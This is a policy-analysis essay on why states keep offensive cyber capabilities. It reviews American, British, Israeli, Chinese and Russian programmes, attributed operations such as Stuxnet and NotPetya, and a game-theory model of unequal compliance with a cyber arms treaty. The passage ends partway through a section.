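In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, gave *The Washington Post* a classified American intelligence budget. The resulting story, which The Japan Times carried as *Secret documents detail U.S. war in cyberspace* (2013), reported that American intelligence services conducted 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011. Most of these operations targeted Iran, Russia, China and North Korea. A $652 million project called GENIE broke into foreign networks and put implants in computers, routers and firewalls. NDTV (2013), an Indian broadcaster, reported from the same leak that GENIE was expected to control at least 85,000 implants by the end of 2013, about four times as many as in 2008.

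The count of operations probably leaves out most spying. American officials at the time used "offensive" for operations that manipulate, disrupt or destroy data or machines. If the budget used the word the same way, the agencies carried out a few hundred such operations a year, while tens of thousands of implants collected information or waited for commands. The figures are old, and they come from a budget document, where an agency has some reason to make a programme look productive. They are still the most detailed public measure of how much any of the five states relied on hacked computers.

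When American agencies find a software flaw, officials from several departments decide whether to tell the software's maker or keep the flaw secret, through what is called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Rules published in 2017 direct them to consider how widely people use the product and how likely others are to find the flaw, and to weigh this against the flaw's value for intelligence, policing and military operations. An agreement with a foreign partner or a private seller can restrict what the government may disclose.

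The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* states that the government disclosed 39 vulnerabilities in the 2023 fiscal year. Ten were cases from earlier years that officials had reconsidered, which suggests that agencies kept some flaws for a time before disclosing them. The government did not know how many of the 39 the makers had since fixed. It also did not reveal how many vulnerabilities it had kept secret, as Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* points out. Even a complete count would be a poor measure of how much agencies rely on hacking, because one flaw in a common router can be worth more to a spy than dozens in obscure programs.

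### From "defend forward" to the strategy of 2026

Until 2018, American military doctrine focused more on deterring attacks and repairing the damage. The Pentagon's strategy of that year called for more cyber activity in peacetime as well as in war, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon’s Updated Cyber Strategy Focuses on ‘Assertively Defending’ U.S. Interests* (2018). The strategy introduced "defend forward", which means stopping a hostile operation at its source before it reaches American networks. This is part of "persistent engagement", the idea that American operators should be in constant contact with their rivals to influence what those rivals do and make their operations harder.

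To stop an attack at its source, an operator usually has to know what the attacker is planning and which machines the attacker uses. Often the best way to learn this is to already have access to those machines. The doctrine therefore depends on espionage, even when its purpose is defence. In the public summary of its 2018 strategy, the Pentagon said it would use cyber operations to collect intelligence and to prepare capabilities for a crisis or war.

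In March 2026 the White House (2026) published a national cyber strategy and promised to "deploy the full suite" of defensive and offensive operations. A contributor to RUSI's *Brief, Bold and Beautiful?*, a set of reactions collected by a London defence institute, calls the emphasis on disrupting adversaries before they act a major departure. But The Strategist's *Washington’s 2026 cyber strategy normalises offensive operations* describes it as an evolution that began in 2018 and continued under President Biden. The continuity matters more here because it means administrations of both parties have built their defence on access to other countries' networks.

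In *Statement of Ms. Katherine Sutton* (2026), the Pentagon's senior official for cyber policy told a House committee that "a purely defensive posture is no longer sufficient". She said that willingness to project power through cyberspace was essential to preserving stability and "U.S. military comparative advantage". She also argued that states which adopt AI first will gain an advantage over those that follow quickly. A department asking Congress for support will naturally stress competition, but she was still saying publicly that the United States wants to stay ahead.

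In the same statement, Sutton said that China had gone "far beyond traditional espionage" by prepositioning disruptive capabilities in American infrastructure. Distinguishing prepositioning from espionage lets American officials condemn Chinese access without condemning spying in general, but the distinction would be hard to write into a treaty.

### What the United States pays for

One person heads both the NSA and Cyber Command, which runs American military cyber operations. In *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd*, Rudd (2026) told senators that holding both jobs allows one person to make decisions "at the speed of war". He also said that one of the command's primary sources on cyber threats is intelligence collected under Section 702, a law that lets agencies collect foreigners' communications with the help of American companies. The two organizations work so closely together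 that it would be hard to limit Cyber Command without also limiting the NSA.

According to Nextgov's *Cyber Command carried out over 8,000 missions in 2025, director says* (2026), Rudd also told the House that the command's missions had risen by 25 per cent in a year. He did not break the figure down. The command defends networks as well as attacking them, so the 8,000 missions cannot be compared with the 231 operations of 2011 to measure growth in American hacking.

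The Pentagon's cyber budget is also rising, and it too covers a mixture of work. The Pentagon requested about $14.5 billion for cyberspace activities in the 2025 fiscal year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Department of Defense Cyber Budget Request*. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, puts the 2026 budget at about $15.1 billion and the 2027 request at nearly $20.5 billion. Of the 2027 request, $12.1 billion would go to items such as securing weapons systems and replacing old encryption, and $7.7 billion to cyberspace operations. Cyber Command would get $4.1 billion of the operations money, and other bodies, including the NSA, would get the rest. Not all of the $7.7 billion is for offence, and these totals do not show how much the intelligence agencies spend on hacking from their secret budgets.

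A smaller budget item shows more clearly what the government buys. HigherGov's *Cyber Operations Technology Support*, compiled from budget documents, describes two projects, "Cyber Weapons/Tools" and "Cyber Weapons Tools/Hard Targets", that pay for payloads, exploits, implants and supporting systems. GENIE used implants to take control of foreign machines, and here the Pentagon lists implants under weapons. The budget does not distinguish weapons from spying tools, which a treaty would have to do to ban only the weapons.

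Washington is widening the group that may use such tools. Defense One's *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say* (2026) reported in September that the administration had decided to let vetted companies carry out approved operations against foreign criminal groups. The NSA's deputy director had also said the agency wanted access to "all the models" and was talking to leading AI developers. A limit that covered only government agencies would not apply to the vetted companies.

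### How much Britain and Israel disclose

Much less is documented about countries other than the United States. Faesen and colleagues gave the United States their top mark for declared capability, which required official detail on matters such as units, staff, budgets and methods. Britain received a 4, which required published information on command structures, missions and principles. Israel and China received a 3, which a country could earn with a single official document mentioning that it had an offensive capability.

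Britain's National Cyber Force, set up in 2020, combines staff from the armed forces, the signals intelligence agency GCHQ and the foreign intelligence service MI6. In *Responsible Cyber Power in Practice* (2023), it says it has disrupted terrorist groups, countered state disinformation and protected military deployments. It emphasises what it calls cognitive effect. For example, if a group's messages keep failing to arrive, its members may start to distrust their equipment or one another, and they may never learn that anyone interfered. Such operations depend on good intelligence about how the group communicates and whom its members trust.

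The document explains principles but gives few details of real operations, so readers cannot check whether the force keeps to them. Huskaj notes that the decision thresholds and legal authorities of such units remain opaque. Britain has a published system of warrants, reviewed by judges, for hacking by its intelligence agencies. In 2018, GCHQ also published an outline of how it decides whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret. The default is to disclose, but the agency can keep a flaw secret when the intelligence case is strong enough.

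Recent British defence plans suggest that cyber operations will be more closely integrated with conventional military force. In 2025 the government announced a Cyber and Electromagnetic Command to lead the defence of military networks and coordinate offensive work with the National Cyber Force. It also promised more than £1 billion for a "digital targeting web" that will link sensors to weapons, so that one unit can find a target and another can strike it with a missile or a cyber operation. The published plans do not show how much of this money will pay for hacking.

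Israel discloses less. Unit 8200, its main signals intelligence unit, belongs to the army's intelligence directorate. The army's published strategy of 2015 lists defence, intelligence collection and attack as activities in cyberspace, but does not describe the forces that carry them out. In a rare disclosure in 2018, the army said that Unit 8200 had helped stop an Islamic State plot to bomb an airliner leaving Australia. The army had an obvious interest in publicising the story. The unit still failed to foresee the Hamas attack of October 2023, and its commander resigned over that failure in 2024.

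Unit 8200 also has close ties to business. It trains conscripts who later found or join security companies, such as Gil Shwed, who co-founded the firewall maker Check Point. The defence ministry licenses spyware exports, so the government has a direct say in which foreign customers receive Israeli hacking tools. In September 2025 Microsoft withdrew some cloud and AI services from a unit of the defence ministry, after *The Guardian* and its partners reported that Unit 8200 had stored recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. A capability limit would therefore affect an Israeli export industry as well as an intelligence unit, though no public document shows how much weight the government gives to each.

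### What rules and leaks reveal about China and Russia

China does not publish how its agencies decide which flaws to keep, but its rules give the state early knowledge of many flaws. Since September 2021, companies that sell network products in China have had to report vulnerabilities to the industry ministry within 48 hours of learning of them. The rules also restrict researchers' freedom to publish a flaw before a fix exists, or to give unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. Cary and Del Rosso's *Sleight of Hand* (Atlantic Council, 2023) traces how these reports reach other Chinese bodies, including part of the Ministry of State Security, the civilian intelligence agency.

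China's rules on reporting software flaws serve an ordinary defensive purpose, since a government that learns of a flaw early can warn its companies. Early notice also gives its intelligence agencies a chance to exploit the flaw before it is fixed. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the rules had probably contributed to a rise in zero-day attacks from China, but the rise alone doesn't establish where the attackers got the flaws. The American process deals mainly with flaws that government agencies have found or bought, while under the Chinese rules the government also learns of flaws that private companies discover.

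In April 2024 China abolished the Strategic Support Force, which had combined military space, cyber and electronic warfare units since 2015. It created a separate Cyberspace Force that reports to the top military leadership. Rudd describes the military's cyber force as substantial and says China's own security and technology industries support it. Outsiders can learn from the reorganisation who commands the units, but not what share of their work is spying.

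A leak from i-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor, reveals more about civilian intelligence. In February 2024 somebody posted hundreds of its internal files online, including contracts, product brochures and staff chats. The files describe intrusions into foreign governments and telecommunications companies, and in the chats employees complain about low pay. American prosecutors later alleged that i-Soon charged Chinese security agencies between about $10,000 and $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into. They also alleged that it hacked some victims on its own initiative and then looked for a buyer among dozens of state security and police offices.

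The leak and the charges describe a market in stolen information and show little sign of preparations for war. One contractor cannot represent the whole Chinese programme, though, and the military units that would attack infrastructure may buy little from companies like i-Soon. The files do show that many local offices had come to depend on hacking for routine intelligence. If China signed a strict limit on offensive cyber capability, it would have to cut off that source of intelligence.

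Russia's official documents mostly attribute cyber operations to foreign states. In its *Doctrine of Information Security* (2016), the government complains that other states are building up the means to attack Russian infrastructure and that their intelligence services spy on Russian agencies and companies. It also calls for improving the armed forces' means of "information confrontation", a term that covers both technical attacks and influence on what people think. Faesen and colleagues observe that several states conduct offensive operations but refuse to discuss them, arguing that discussion would militarise a peaceful domain.

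Two sets of leaked files show some of the work that contractors did for Russia's intelligence services. In 2019 hackers stole files from SyTech, which worked for the Federal Security Service, and passed them to journalists. The projects included collecting data from social media and identifying users of Tor, a network that hides people's locations. In 2023 a group of news organisations published the Vulkan files, from a Moscow contractor that worked for military and civilian intelligence. One Vulkan system, Scan-V, was meant to search the internet for vulnerable machines and store the results for later use. Another, Crystal-2V, was for training staff to attack rail, air and sea transport systems.

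The Vulkan files are good evidence that Russian agencies wanted a shared store of targets and training in sabotage. They do not show whether the agencies ever used the finished systems, and contractors' plans tend to promise more than the customer receives. Like the i-Soon leak, the files reached the public because of one disgruntled or hostile person, so which agencies outsiders can study depends partly on chance.

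The uneven evidence affects any comparison of motives. An American budget can show that the government pays for exploits year after year, while the Russian files show what two companies offered or built. Faesen and colleagues profiled China in 14 pages and the United States in four, probably because Western governments and companies report more on their rivals than on one another. American documents are easier to find, but this does not show that the United States relies on hacking more than the others do.

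### Is cyber conflict mainly an intelligence contest?

Joshua Rovner, an American political scientist, argued in *Cyber War as an Intelligence Contest* (2019) that comparing cyber conflict with war leads people to misunderstand it. In Rovner's view, rivals hack one another to collect better information, use it to improve their position, weaken each other's institutions and capabilities, and prepare access for a future conflict. Spies did all of this before computers existed. Governments should therefore not expect a formal treaty to end hacking, or threats to deter it, since nobody has ever deterred espionage.

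The institutions fit the description of an intelligence contest well. The head of the NSA commands American military hackers, GCHQ supplies much of Britain's National Cyber Force, and Israel's Unit 8200 belongs to military intelligence. The i-Soon price list also fits that description.

Critics often object that Rovner's definition is too broad. If it includes sabotage and prepositioning, then nearly everything short of open war counts as intelligence, and no likely event could prove the theory wrong. Recent American planning is a better test because it concerns war itself. Defense One reports that the Pentagon wants commanders to plan the use of tools that disrupt enemy communications together with airstrikes, and that officials cite operations in Venezuela and Iran as examples. Those tools depend on intelligence, but so do bombing raids, which few people would call intelligence operations.

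Fischerkeller, Goldman and Harknett make a different objection in *Cyber Persistence Theory* (2022). They argue that networks keep states in constant contact and that security depends on keeping the initiative. A state can gain power through many small intrusions, none of which would justify a war. *Great Power Cyberpolitics and Global Cyberhegemony* (2025) gives the example of China's attempts to steal data on the American F-35 fighter. If China can use the data to build a better aircraft, the theft has changed the military balance directly, beyond informing a decision. Rovner could answer that industrial espionage is also an old form of intelligence work. The dispute is partly about what counts as intelligence, but it also affects policy. Under persistence theory, governments should keep operating because a pause gives up the initiative.

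The 2025 article defends a third view. It examines American cyber policies from 2003 to 2023 and concludes that the United States uses offensive strategies to seek global dominance in cyberspace, where oceans do not limit a state's reach. If so, the United States refuses binding limits mainly because it wants to keep its advantage. The study covers only one country, chosen because the theory was built around it, and the author concedes that secrecy makes it hard to link states' actions to their motives. Sutton's testimony supports the conclusion, but it cannot show whether the United States would accept limits if it fell behind.

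These theories make different predictions about weaker powers. If the United States refuses limits to preserve its dominance, a rival that is behind should welcome a strict capability limit. If it refuses in order to protect its intelligence gathering, the rival should refuse too, because it would lose its own supply of stolen information. Russia and China's call for a treaty seems to support the dominance theory, but Russia's outline would limit only how states use their tools, as the intelligence theory would predict.

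## What attributed operations show about the worth of offensive capability

Operations that investigators have traced to particular governments are better evidence of whether hacking achieves anything than budgets and leaked files, which show what governments pay for but seldom the results. These operations also help to estimate what a state would give up under a limit, since losing a source of intelligence is different from losing a way to win wars or force concessions.

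### Espionage: SolarWinds and Salt Typhoon

In 2020 hackers hid a back door in an update to Orion, a network-management program made by the American company SolarWinds. Customers installed the update without suspicion because it came from SolarWinds. The company estimated that 18,000 customers were affected, according to Janes, a defence publisher. The hackers went further into a much smaller group, which the White House in early 2021 put at nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. The State, Justice, Energy and Treasury departments disclosed breaches, according to The Record's *White House formally blames Russian intelligence service SVR for SolarWinds hack*.

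The security company FireEye found the back door in December 2020 while investigating a theft of its tools. By then the hackers had been inside some networks for most of a year. In April 2021 the American and British governments attributed the campaign to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service. American agencies had "high confidence" in this judgement, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2021), but they did not publish the intelligence behind it. Russian officials had disputed earlier press reports that blamed Moscow.

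Outsiders do not know what the SVR learned. The hackers got into the email of senior officials at the Treasury, which runs American sanctions, and any Russian government would want to read that email. The known consequences for Russia were small. The United States expelled ten people from Russia's diplomatic mission and imposed sanctions, partly in response to other Russian conduct. The White House noted that the SVR could have spied on or disrupted more than 16,000 computer systems. No public evidence suggests that it tried to disrupt any, and doing so would have exposed its access.

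Salt Typhoon is Microsoft's name for a group of Chinese hackers who broke into telephone companies. In November 2024 American agencies said that hackers linked to China had stolen customers' call records and the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics. The hackers had also copied information about court-ordered wiretaps, which could help Chinese intelligence work out which of its agents the FBI was watching. In August 2025 agencies from 13 countries linked the activity to three Chinese companies and published technical details of its methods. China denies involvement. The hackers had relied mostly on publicly known flaws, so the campaign probably used up few valuable exploits.

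The United States imposed sanctions on one of the three companies. In December 2024, weeks after the first official statement, American officials still could not say for certain that the phone companies had removed the hackers. Both campaigns gave a government long access to its main rival's communications, and the punishment in each case was mild enough for an intelligence service to accept in return.

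### Prepositioning: Volt Typhoon

Another Chinese group, Volt Typhoon, got into the networks of American communications, energy, transport and water companies. Microsoft and several governments publicly described the group in 2023. In February 2024 the United States and its closest intelligence partners said the hackers had kept access to some victims for at least five years. The hackers mostly used stolen passwords and the administration tools already on the machines, so their activity looked much like normal work by the companies' staff.

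American agencies inferred from the hackers' choice of targets that the purpose was disruption in a future crisis. Water companies hold few diplomatic secrets, and the hackers looked for ways to move from office computers to the equipment that runs pumps and power lines. This evidence of intent is weaker than evidence of an attack would be. China's computer virus response centre has said that Volt Typhoon is a criminal gang and that Washington invented the link to Beijing. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that Chinese officials had come close to admitting the intrusions at a private meeting in Geneva, and that the Americans present took their remarks as a warning about Taiwan.

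Nobody has reported any blackout or other disruption from Volt Typhoon, so its results are unknown. If its purpose is to make an American president hesitate before defending Taiwan, it may already be working, or it may have no effect. Discovery has somewhat reduced its value, because the FBI removed the group's software from hundreds of routers used to hide its traffic, and infrastructure companies now know what to look for.

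### Sabotage: Stuxnet, NotPetya and a ransomware gang

Stuxnet was a program that damaged centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main uranium enrichment plant. A centrifuge separates the uranium needed for reactor fuel or a bomb by spinning gas in a very fast rotor. An early version of Stuxnet raised the gas pressure inside the machines. A later version sped the rotors up from the normal 63,000 revolutions a minute to 84,600 for fifteen minutes, according to *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013), which reconstructed the attack from the code and photographs of the plant. About a month later, it slowed them almost to a stop and then sped them up again. A rotor vibrates when it passes through certain speeds, and any pass can break it. During the attack, a control screen that monitored the rotors would have kept showing the last normal reading.

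The usual attribution to the United States and Israel rests largely on a *New York Times* article of June 2012, reprinted as a case for law students in *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran* (D'Ascanio, 2015). Unnamed participants told the newspaper that President George W. Bush had begun the operation, that the NSA and an Israeli unit had written the program, and that President Obama had ordered more attacks even after the program escaped onto the internet. Forensic studies of the code did not settle who wrote it. When the article appeared, the United States had never admitted using a cyber weapon.

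The extent of the damage from Stuxnet is uncertain. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, used reports from United Nations nuclear inspectors to show that Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. The newspaper's sources also spoke of nearly 1,000, but they put the loss in the summer of 2010, after Stuxnet was discovered. Even without an attack, up to ten per cent of Iran's centrifuges broke each year. The plant's output of enriched uranium rose while the machines were failing, though it stayed well below what they were designed to produce.

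Estimates of the delay to Iran's programme vary just as widely. Langner puts it at two years. He believes the attackers wanted to wear the centrifuges out slowly, since their code left the plant's protection system running during the attacks on rotor speed. Rebecca Slayton, a Cornell scholar, puts the delay at under three months in the Belfer Center's *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*. She concludes that Stuxnet probably cost the attackers more than it cost Iran. They needed to know how Iranian engineers set the pressure in the centrifuges, and hacking alone could not tell them because engineers tend to share such knowledge in conversation. The Americans also tested Stuxnet on centrifuges that Libya had surrendered.

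The attackers suffered other setbacks after the program became public. Foreign experts took it apart and published how it worked. Huskaj writes that the program prompted many states to speed up their own offensive programmes. Iran flooded American banks' websites with traffic between 2011 and 2013 and wiped computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco in 2012, although the timing alone does not prove that it was retaliating.

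Russia's NotPetya did far more damage, but Russia gained little from it that outsiders can identify. In June 2017 hackers sent it through updates to an accounting program that many Ukrainian companies used for their taxes. It scrambled the contents of each computer and displayed a ransom demand, but paying could not restore the files. Ukrainian banks, ministries and airports lost access to their systems within hours. NotPetya then spread by itself through the internal networks of foreign companies with offices in Ukraine.

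NotPetya forced the Danish shipping company Maersk to reinstall about 45,000 computers and cost it up to $300 million. The drug maker Merck and a European subsidiary of FedEx also suffered badly, and the infection even reached the Russian oil company Rosneft. Tom Bossert, a White House adviser at the time, later estimated the worldwide damage at about $10 billion. Britain, the United States and others blamed the Russian military in February 2018. In 2020 American prosecutors charged six named officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, over NotPetya and other attacks and described each officer's role, but none has stood trial. Ukraine did not change any of the policies that Russia wanted it to change.

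Britain's best-documented operation had a narrower target, LockBit, then the most active ransomware gang in the world. In February 2024 Britain's National Crime Agency, working with the FBI and police from several other countries, took over the gang's systems. Police seized 34 servers, froze more than 200 cryptocurrency accounts and announced the operation on the gang's own website. In May they named its leader, a Russian citizen. The agency said LockBit's monthly attacks in Britain had fallen by 73 per cent. But the gang had a new site within a week of the takeover, and some of its members probably moved to other gangs.

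Britain also says it has hacked Islamic State. The director of GCHQ said in 2018 that a long campaign had hindered the group's ability to coordinate attacks and at times made it almost impossible for it to spread propaganda online. Air strikes and ground forces were taking the group's territory in the same period, and nobody outside government can separate their effects from those of the hacking. The LockBit case is easier to check because victims and security companies could see the gang's activity fall. It also complicates any limit on offensive capability, because police had to break into other people's computers to disrupt the gang.

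### Support to war: Iran in 2025 and 2026

During Israel's war with Iran in June 2025, a group calling itself Predatory Sparrow disrupted a state-owned Iranian bank and destroyed about $90 million in cryptocurrency at an Iranian exchange. Many researchers link the group to Israel, which has not acknowledged it. *The Four Hour Cyber War on Iran* (Uren, 2026) recounts how US Cyber Command helped to blind Iranian air defences before American aircraft bombed nuclear sites that same month. The Atlantic Council judged that cyber activity in the war was incremental and mainly useful for enabling other operations. Small Wars Journal (2025) went further and argued that hacking had produced no meaningful battlefield effect in Ukraine, Gaza or Iran, although some of the most capable cyber powers had taken part.

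The war that began on 28 February 2026 provides stronger evidence of military value. General Dan Caine, the top American military officer, described Cyber Command and Space Command as "first movers" that disrupted Iranian communications and sensors before the bombing, according to The Record's *Cyber Command disrupted Iranian comms, sensors, top general says*. The *Financial Times* reported, citing people familiar with the operation, that Israel had access to nearly all of Tehran's traffic cameras. One showed where senior officials' bodyguards parked at the compound of Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Israel used the cameras and hacked phone networks to confirm that a meeting there was going ahead. It then disrupted nearby mobile phones so that nobody could warn Khamenei's guards before the strike that killed him.

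RUSI's *Fog, Proxies and Uncertainty* adds that the CIA had given Israel information from a human source about Khamenei's location. The hacking therefore confirmed and refined that information, and aircraft carried out the killing. Even so, this is probably the clearest public case of years of access contributing to a major military result.

The advantage was brief. Israeli sources said the camera feeds became less useful once bombs fell, because officials abandoned their routines and went to bunkers. About four hours into the attack, Iran cut most of the country off from the internet. Uren suggests that the more effective a hacking campaign is, the more likely the victim is to take a step this drastic. But Iran also shuts down the internet when it fears protests, so the hacking may not have been the reason.

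Iran's own operations achieved much less. In March, Iranian hackers using the name Handala wiped thousands of devices at Stryker, an American maker of medical equipment. JISS's *Influence Operations Disguised as Cyber Operations* links the group to Iran's intelligence ministry. The attack disrupted medical supplies, and the FBI then seized four of Handala's web domains. CSIS's *Demystifying Iranian Cyber Operations in the U.S.-Iran Conflict* judged such operations unlikely to change the course of the war. Israel recorded about 4,800 hostile incidents in June 2026, up from 1,600 a year earlier, according to The Express Tribune's *Iran cyberattacks on Israel surged in 2026, Israeli cyber chief says* (2026). The head of Israel's cyber directorate said it had so far repelled the attacks on critical infrastructure, but that smaller companies often had their computers wiped.

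Iran may have held back against the United States to avoid a heavier response. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at the American military academy at West Point, says this cannot explain Iran's weak results against Israel, since the two countries were already firing missiles at each other. It attributes those results to a lack of preparation, because serious effects usually depend on access that takes months or years to build, and a state that starts after the shooting begins has to break into networks whose defenders are already on alert. Jon Lindsay, a scholar of cybersecurity, offers another explanation in an April 2026 newspaper article, *Iran Is Losing the Cyberwar, Not the Real War*. The United States and Israel had been bombing Iran's cyber headquarters and hunting its hackers, which would have made it hard for the hackers to work.

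Both explanations make peacetime access look more valuable. The United States and Israel had that access on the first day of the war, and Iran mostly did not. The war therefore supports the reasoning that American officials attribute to Volt Typhoon, though Iran, which is weaker and partly isolated, is an easier target than the United States would be for China.

### Successes that nobody reports

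Espionage has the strongest record among these purposes. Support to the opening hours of a war comes second, and it depended heavily on espionage. Sabotage has worked against narrow targets for limited periods, and prepositioning has little public record apart from the Iran war. This ranking relies on operations that somebody discovered and chose to publish, which are not a representative sample.

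Well-executed espionage goes unreported. In 2007, someone submitted an early version of Stuxnet to a public virus-checking service, and no security company understood what it was. Langner thinks it might never have come to light if the attackers had not later released a version that was easier to detect and still contained the old code. Disruption is much harder to hide because victims notice when their computers stop working. Lindsay therefore argues that unseen Iranian activity is more likely to be espionage than sabotage. If that holds for other countries, the public record understates how much states gain from espionage in particular.

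Western governments and companies publish most attributions, which also tilts the record towards Russian and Chinese intrusions. Accusations against the United States usually come with less public evidence. In 2023 the Russian company Kaspersky published a detailed study of spyware on its own employees' iPhones but did not name a culprit. The same day, Russia's FSB blamed the NSA for a similar campaign without publishing proof. In 2025 China's Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of breaking into the centre that keeps China's official time.

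Governments have recently begun to publicize some of their successes. After the American raid that captured Venezuela's president in January 2026, President Trump claimed credit for a blackout in Caracas. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, calls his decision to do so unprecedented. Such claims add information, but leaders choose which successes to claim, and Venezuela's electricity grid was already in serious decay. Hackers also exaggerate. Handala announced a "new era of cyberwarfare" after an attack that did not affect the fighting.

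### Poor at coercion, hard to give up

Coercion means using harm, or the threat of it, to make an opponent change its behaviour. Brandon Valeriano, who has helped compile data on cyber conflicts between rival states, wrote in a review for ISSF, a forum for security scholars, that seriously damaging cyber operations meant to compel an opponent are rare and much less useful than other means of coercion.

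Norland, an invented country, would have trouble using its access to Sudland's power company to coerce Sudland. Sudland might not believe a general threat to "cause harm." If Norland named the power company, the company's engineers would search the network and probably remove Norland's access. If Norland caused a blackout without warning, Sudland could restore power within hours or days, and it would have less reason to give in because Norland might not be able to cause another. Norland would also have to give up secrecy and admit responsibility so that Sudland knew whose demands to meet.

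Stuxnet is a possible exception. Perkovich and Levite report that some observers think it helped persuade Iran to accept limits on its nuclear programme. On this view, the discovery that foreigners had got inside the plant mattered more than the broken centrifuges, because Iran's leaders could no longer be confident of building a bomb in secret. Iran was also under heavy economic sanctions, so it is impossible to isolate Stuxnet's contribution. In June 2025 the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, which suggests that any restraint had not lasted.

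A government can still value offensive cyber tools that seldom coerce anyone. In 2006 President Bush had little support for stronger sanctions on Iran and a poor record on claims about other countries' weapons. Stuxnet gave him an option between diplomacy and bombing. Slayton calculates that both the attackers and Iran valued the outcome far above what they spent on it, so even an expensive delay of a few months may have seemed worthwhile. Perkovich and Levite add that no pilot or agent risks capture, the equipment is cheap compared with aircraft, and a victim who would rather not retaliate can save face by keeping quiet about the attack.

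The security company SentinelOne concludes in *Iran War Cyber Threat Landscape* that Iran's most valuable cyber asset is the range of choices that lasting access provides. A state that gave up its access under a treaty would lose those choices and could need years to regain them if the treaty failed.

Slayton disputes part of this case, arguing that defenders need nearly the same skills as attackers, so a state can stay ready for offence by testing and repairing its own systems, without attacking anyone. A limit on operations would then reduce a state's offensive capability less than it appears to. Iran's experience suggests that skill is not enough, because its hackers had years of practice and still lacked access in the places that mattered. Her argument works better for a state that wants to recover its capability eventually than for one that expects to need it in the first hour of a war.

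### The most digitised states have the most to lose

*Great Power Cyberpolitics and Global Cyberhegemony* describes a paradox, noticed by earlier researchers, that the states with the greatest offensive cyber power are often the most vulnerable. Rich, highly digitised economies produce good hackers and large technology companies, but they also run their hospitals, ports and payments on connected computers. Iran's government could still fight when it cut the country off from the internet, whereas the United States or Britain would do enormous damage to its own economy by doing the same.

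NotPetya made this exposure worse and was particularly awkward for Washington because it spread inside networks using an exploit that the NSA had reportedly used. Former officials told *The Washington Post* in 2017 that the agency had used EternalBlue, an exploit for Microsoft Windows, for more than five years, and one compared the intelligence it brought in to fishing with dynamite. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit in April 2017. North Korea used it a month later in WannaCry, which disrupted British hospitals, and Russia then used it in NotPetya. Microsoft had issued a fix in March, but many organisations had not installed it.

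EternalBlue helps explain both the reluctance to accept limits and the case for them. The NSA kept a flaw secret because it was exceptionally useful for spying, and companies in allied countries later paid for the repairs. The agency that benefits from such a flaw is usually better placed to argue for keeping it secret than the shipping companies and hospitals that might suffer, because they do not know it exists.

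A rule that prevented another NotPetya would be worth a great deal to the United States and Britain, perhaps more than some of their own operations. But Russia helped draft the 2015 norm against damaging critical infrastructure, and its military released NotPetya two years later. An American official asked to give up access to Russian networks in exchange for a treaty would have to decide whether one would have stopped the Russian military when the norm did not.

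## The theory of unequal compliance

That official has to guess how Russia would behave after signing, and a Russian official has to make the same guess about the United States. A small model shows how such guesses can stop two governments from making a deal both would prefer. Its numbers are only illustrative, since nobody has measured how much governments value these outcomes.

### A treaty in four numbers

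Suppose two countries, Norland and Sudland, are considering a treaty that would ban offensive cyber capability. Each country faces four possible outcomes.

| Outcome for a state | Symbol | Worth |
|---|---|---|
| It cheats and nobody notices | T | 5 |
| Both states comply | R | 3 |
| Both compete without limits | P | 1 |
| It complies while the other cheats | S | −4 |

A state does best if it cheats unnoticed while its rival complies, because it can keep spying and preparing attacks after the rival has stopped. The rival then does worst, because it has disbanded its hackers but still faces the cheater's. If either state catches the other cheating, the treaty collapses and both return to competition.

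Let d be the probability that the other side catches a cheat. A cheating state then gets 5 with probability 1 − d and 1 with probability d. If it expects its rival to comply, it does at least as well by complying too when:

R ≥ (1 − d)T + dP

A state will therefore comply if d, the chance that its cheating is exposed, is at least (T − R)/(T − P), which here is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5.

Suppose Norland has a free press and talkative companies, so Sudland would catch it cheating with probability 0.7. Sudland is secretive, so Norland would catch it with probability only 0.2. Cheating would bring Norland 2.2 on average, less than the 3 from restraint, so Norland would comply. Cheating would bring Sudland 4.2, so Sudland would cheat. Norland can work this out before it signs. If it signed and complied, it would expect 0.8 × (−4) + 0.2 × 1 = −3, which is worse than the 1 it gets by staying out,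 so it refuses. It could also sign and cheat, but then neither state would keep the treaty and both would still be competing.

Norland refuses even though it prefers mutual restraint to competition. It would sign if it could raise its chance of catching Sudland to 0.5.

Norland might also refuse the treaty because it is far ahead. Suppose each state would certainly catch the other cheating, but Norland's lead makes unlimited competition worth 4 to it, while the treaty is still worth only 3. Norland would refuse, and better inspection could not change that, but a concession from Sudland might. The treaty would raise Sudland's payoff from 1 to 3, so it could offer Norland a concession worth more than 1 and less than 2, perhaps on trade, and both would be better off.

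Fear of unequal compliance and the wish to keep an advantage require different remedies, although a government can have both motives.

Governments are seldom sure that a rival would cheat. If Norland thinks Sudland will comply with probability p, signing is worth 3p − 3(1 − p), which reaches 1 only when p is two-thirds. This threshold depends heavily on how bad it is to comply alone. If Norland can rely on good defences, economic sanctions and ordinary armed forces, it might value sole compliance at 0 instead of −4. It should then sign if it sees at least a 29 per cent chance that Sudland will comply. Officials will demand far more trust if they think complying alone would leave their country disarmed than if they think it would lose only one tool among many.

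### Why the chance of catching a cheat is low

Anyone can write malicious software almost anywhere, so Borghard and Lonergan (2018) conclude in *Why Are There No Cyber Arms Control Agreements?* that inspectors would need access to all of a government's networks to check compliance, which no government would allow. Both then worked for a US Army research institute.

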